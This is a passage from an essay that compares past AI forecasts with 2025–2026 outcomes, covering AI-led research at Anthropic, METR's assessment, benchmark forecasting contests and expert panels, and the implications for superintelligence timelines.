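The 0% was correct, since no company has yet replaced its researchers. The 1% for 2036 looks much too low. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is an obvious weakness.

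Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. He adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this and have to take the factor of two largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on the removed evidence, so there is no reason to think Anthropic dictated the result.

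Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

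The two companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things. Writing code is only part of research, and a laboratory can automate most of its coding and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. Google's position has since shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

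### How recent forecasters scored

The 2016 forecasts were early guesses about a fast-changing field. Forecasters in 2025 had far more evidence, and several groups have now checked their results.

Around the start of 2025, 421 people entered a contest run by the AI Digest website to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were fairly new to the field and expected HLMI to arrive early. The research group Epoch AI compared the entrants' median answers with the results.

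| Measure | When the contest opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
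| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well. Their forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for OSWorld and Cybench, and too high only for SWE-bench. The biggest surprise was revenue, which they underestimated. Part of that error came from the contest, which gave an out-of-date starting figure, but even a forecaster who tripled the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have predicted only $19 billion.

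More conventional experts did worse. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. An earlier study by the institute found that both experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were too low on three other benchmarks.

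A reader's comment under that article shows how few problems the jump involved. The set had only 15, so each counted for almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so they were still wrong, but "five years early" makes a difference of about three problems sound very large.

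Todd's review is the broadest. It covers 18 months of forecasts and finds that nearly everyone expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd was on the LEAP panel and includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panellists predicted. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The contest entrants, who were enthusiasts, did better than the panel on this benchmark, having correctly predicted the 2025 score nearly a year in advance.

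Most panellists also expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the same date, which Todd says they passed by July. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought wildly aggressive, predicted revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved at 70% to 90% of the speed that scenario predicted.

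Todd's rule is that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months happens in six to 18 months. Most other people predicted that progress would come later than it did, and they were furthest off in mathematics. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

Some cautious forecasts were right. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

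### Are the dates for superintelligence too late as well?

People who underestimated AI in 2025 may also be underestimating how soon superintelligence will arrive. Todd traces part of his error to a mistake about how scores grow. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than as a doubling, the same proportional gain as a rise from 10% to 20%. That mistake causes a bigger error in a 20-year forecast than in a one-year forecast. He also gave too much weight to the slower trend from before 2024. Both mistakes would lead a forecaster to predict a later date for superintelligence.

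The misses also go beyond tests that companies could train for. Customers paid far more than forecasters expected, and nobody designed the Riemann hypothesis as a benchmark for current models.

But benchmark results are weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive, for several reasons. Someone can expect high scores and still give a late date because they think the scores measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued publicly that advanced AI is decades away and doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to it. Someone with that view has no reason to change their date when AI passes a benchmark early. The contest supports this, since entrants who gave later dates for HLMI scored at least as well as the rest.

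Benchmarks also cover a biased sample of abilities. Researchers build them for abilities that seem within reach and that a computer can mark, and companies then work to raise the scores. Other abilities, such as wisdom, have no score published each year. Forecasters would therefore look too pessimistic on the measured abilities even if progress on the rest had been as slow as they expected.

Bostrom's definition makes this more serious because it covers practically every field. If AI surpasses people in field 1 at time *T*₁, in field 2 at *T*₂ and so on, superintelligence arrives at roughly

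*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

with a few stragglers forgiven by the word "practically". Mathematics arriving 33 years early does not change the maximum at all if mathematics was never going to be last.

If the 2016 forecast for HLMI is adjusted by how wrong researchers were about one field, the resulting date depends heavily on the field chosen. Researchers expected AI to take 43.4 years to produce publishable theorems, and it took about 10.5, or 24% of the time. If their 45-year forecast for HLMI is shortened in the same proportion, it falls in 2027. They expected superhuman play at Angry Birds in three years, and it took at least 3.9, or 130% of the forecast. If the HLMI forecast is lengthened by that much, it falls after 2070. Neither calculation is a serious forecast, but someone who reasons from early successes in mathematics alone is in effect making the first.

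The best answer to the argument from slow fields is that an AI superhuman at AI research could find better ways to train models in all the other fields, and the slow ones would then catch up together. On this view, only the date for AI research matters, and AI research is more like programming and mathematics than diplomacy. Williams thinks solving the Riemann hypothesis may be close to the kind of mathematical optimisation that makes models better. But METR's judgement tasks also came from AI research, and the models failed them completely.

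None of this tests the fellows themselves, because they made no forecasts about benchmarks. They may have been slower than the machine-learning researchers to see what neural networks could do, or they may have expected everything that has happened and doubted only the final step to superintelligence. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against a fellow who answered "never" because machines could not be creative, but much weaker evidence against one who thought machines could not be wise.

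Even the second kind of fellow should be careful about taking comfort from a low score. The FrontierMath score rose from 2% when the AI Digest contest opened to 94% within two years. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November 2026, which is good evidence of what that month's models could do, but we can't infer much from it about the models of 2028.
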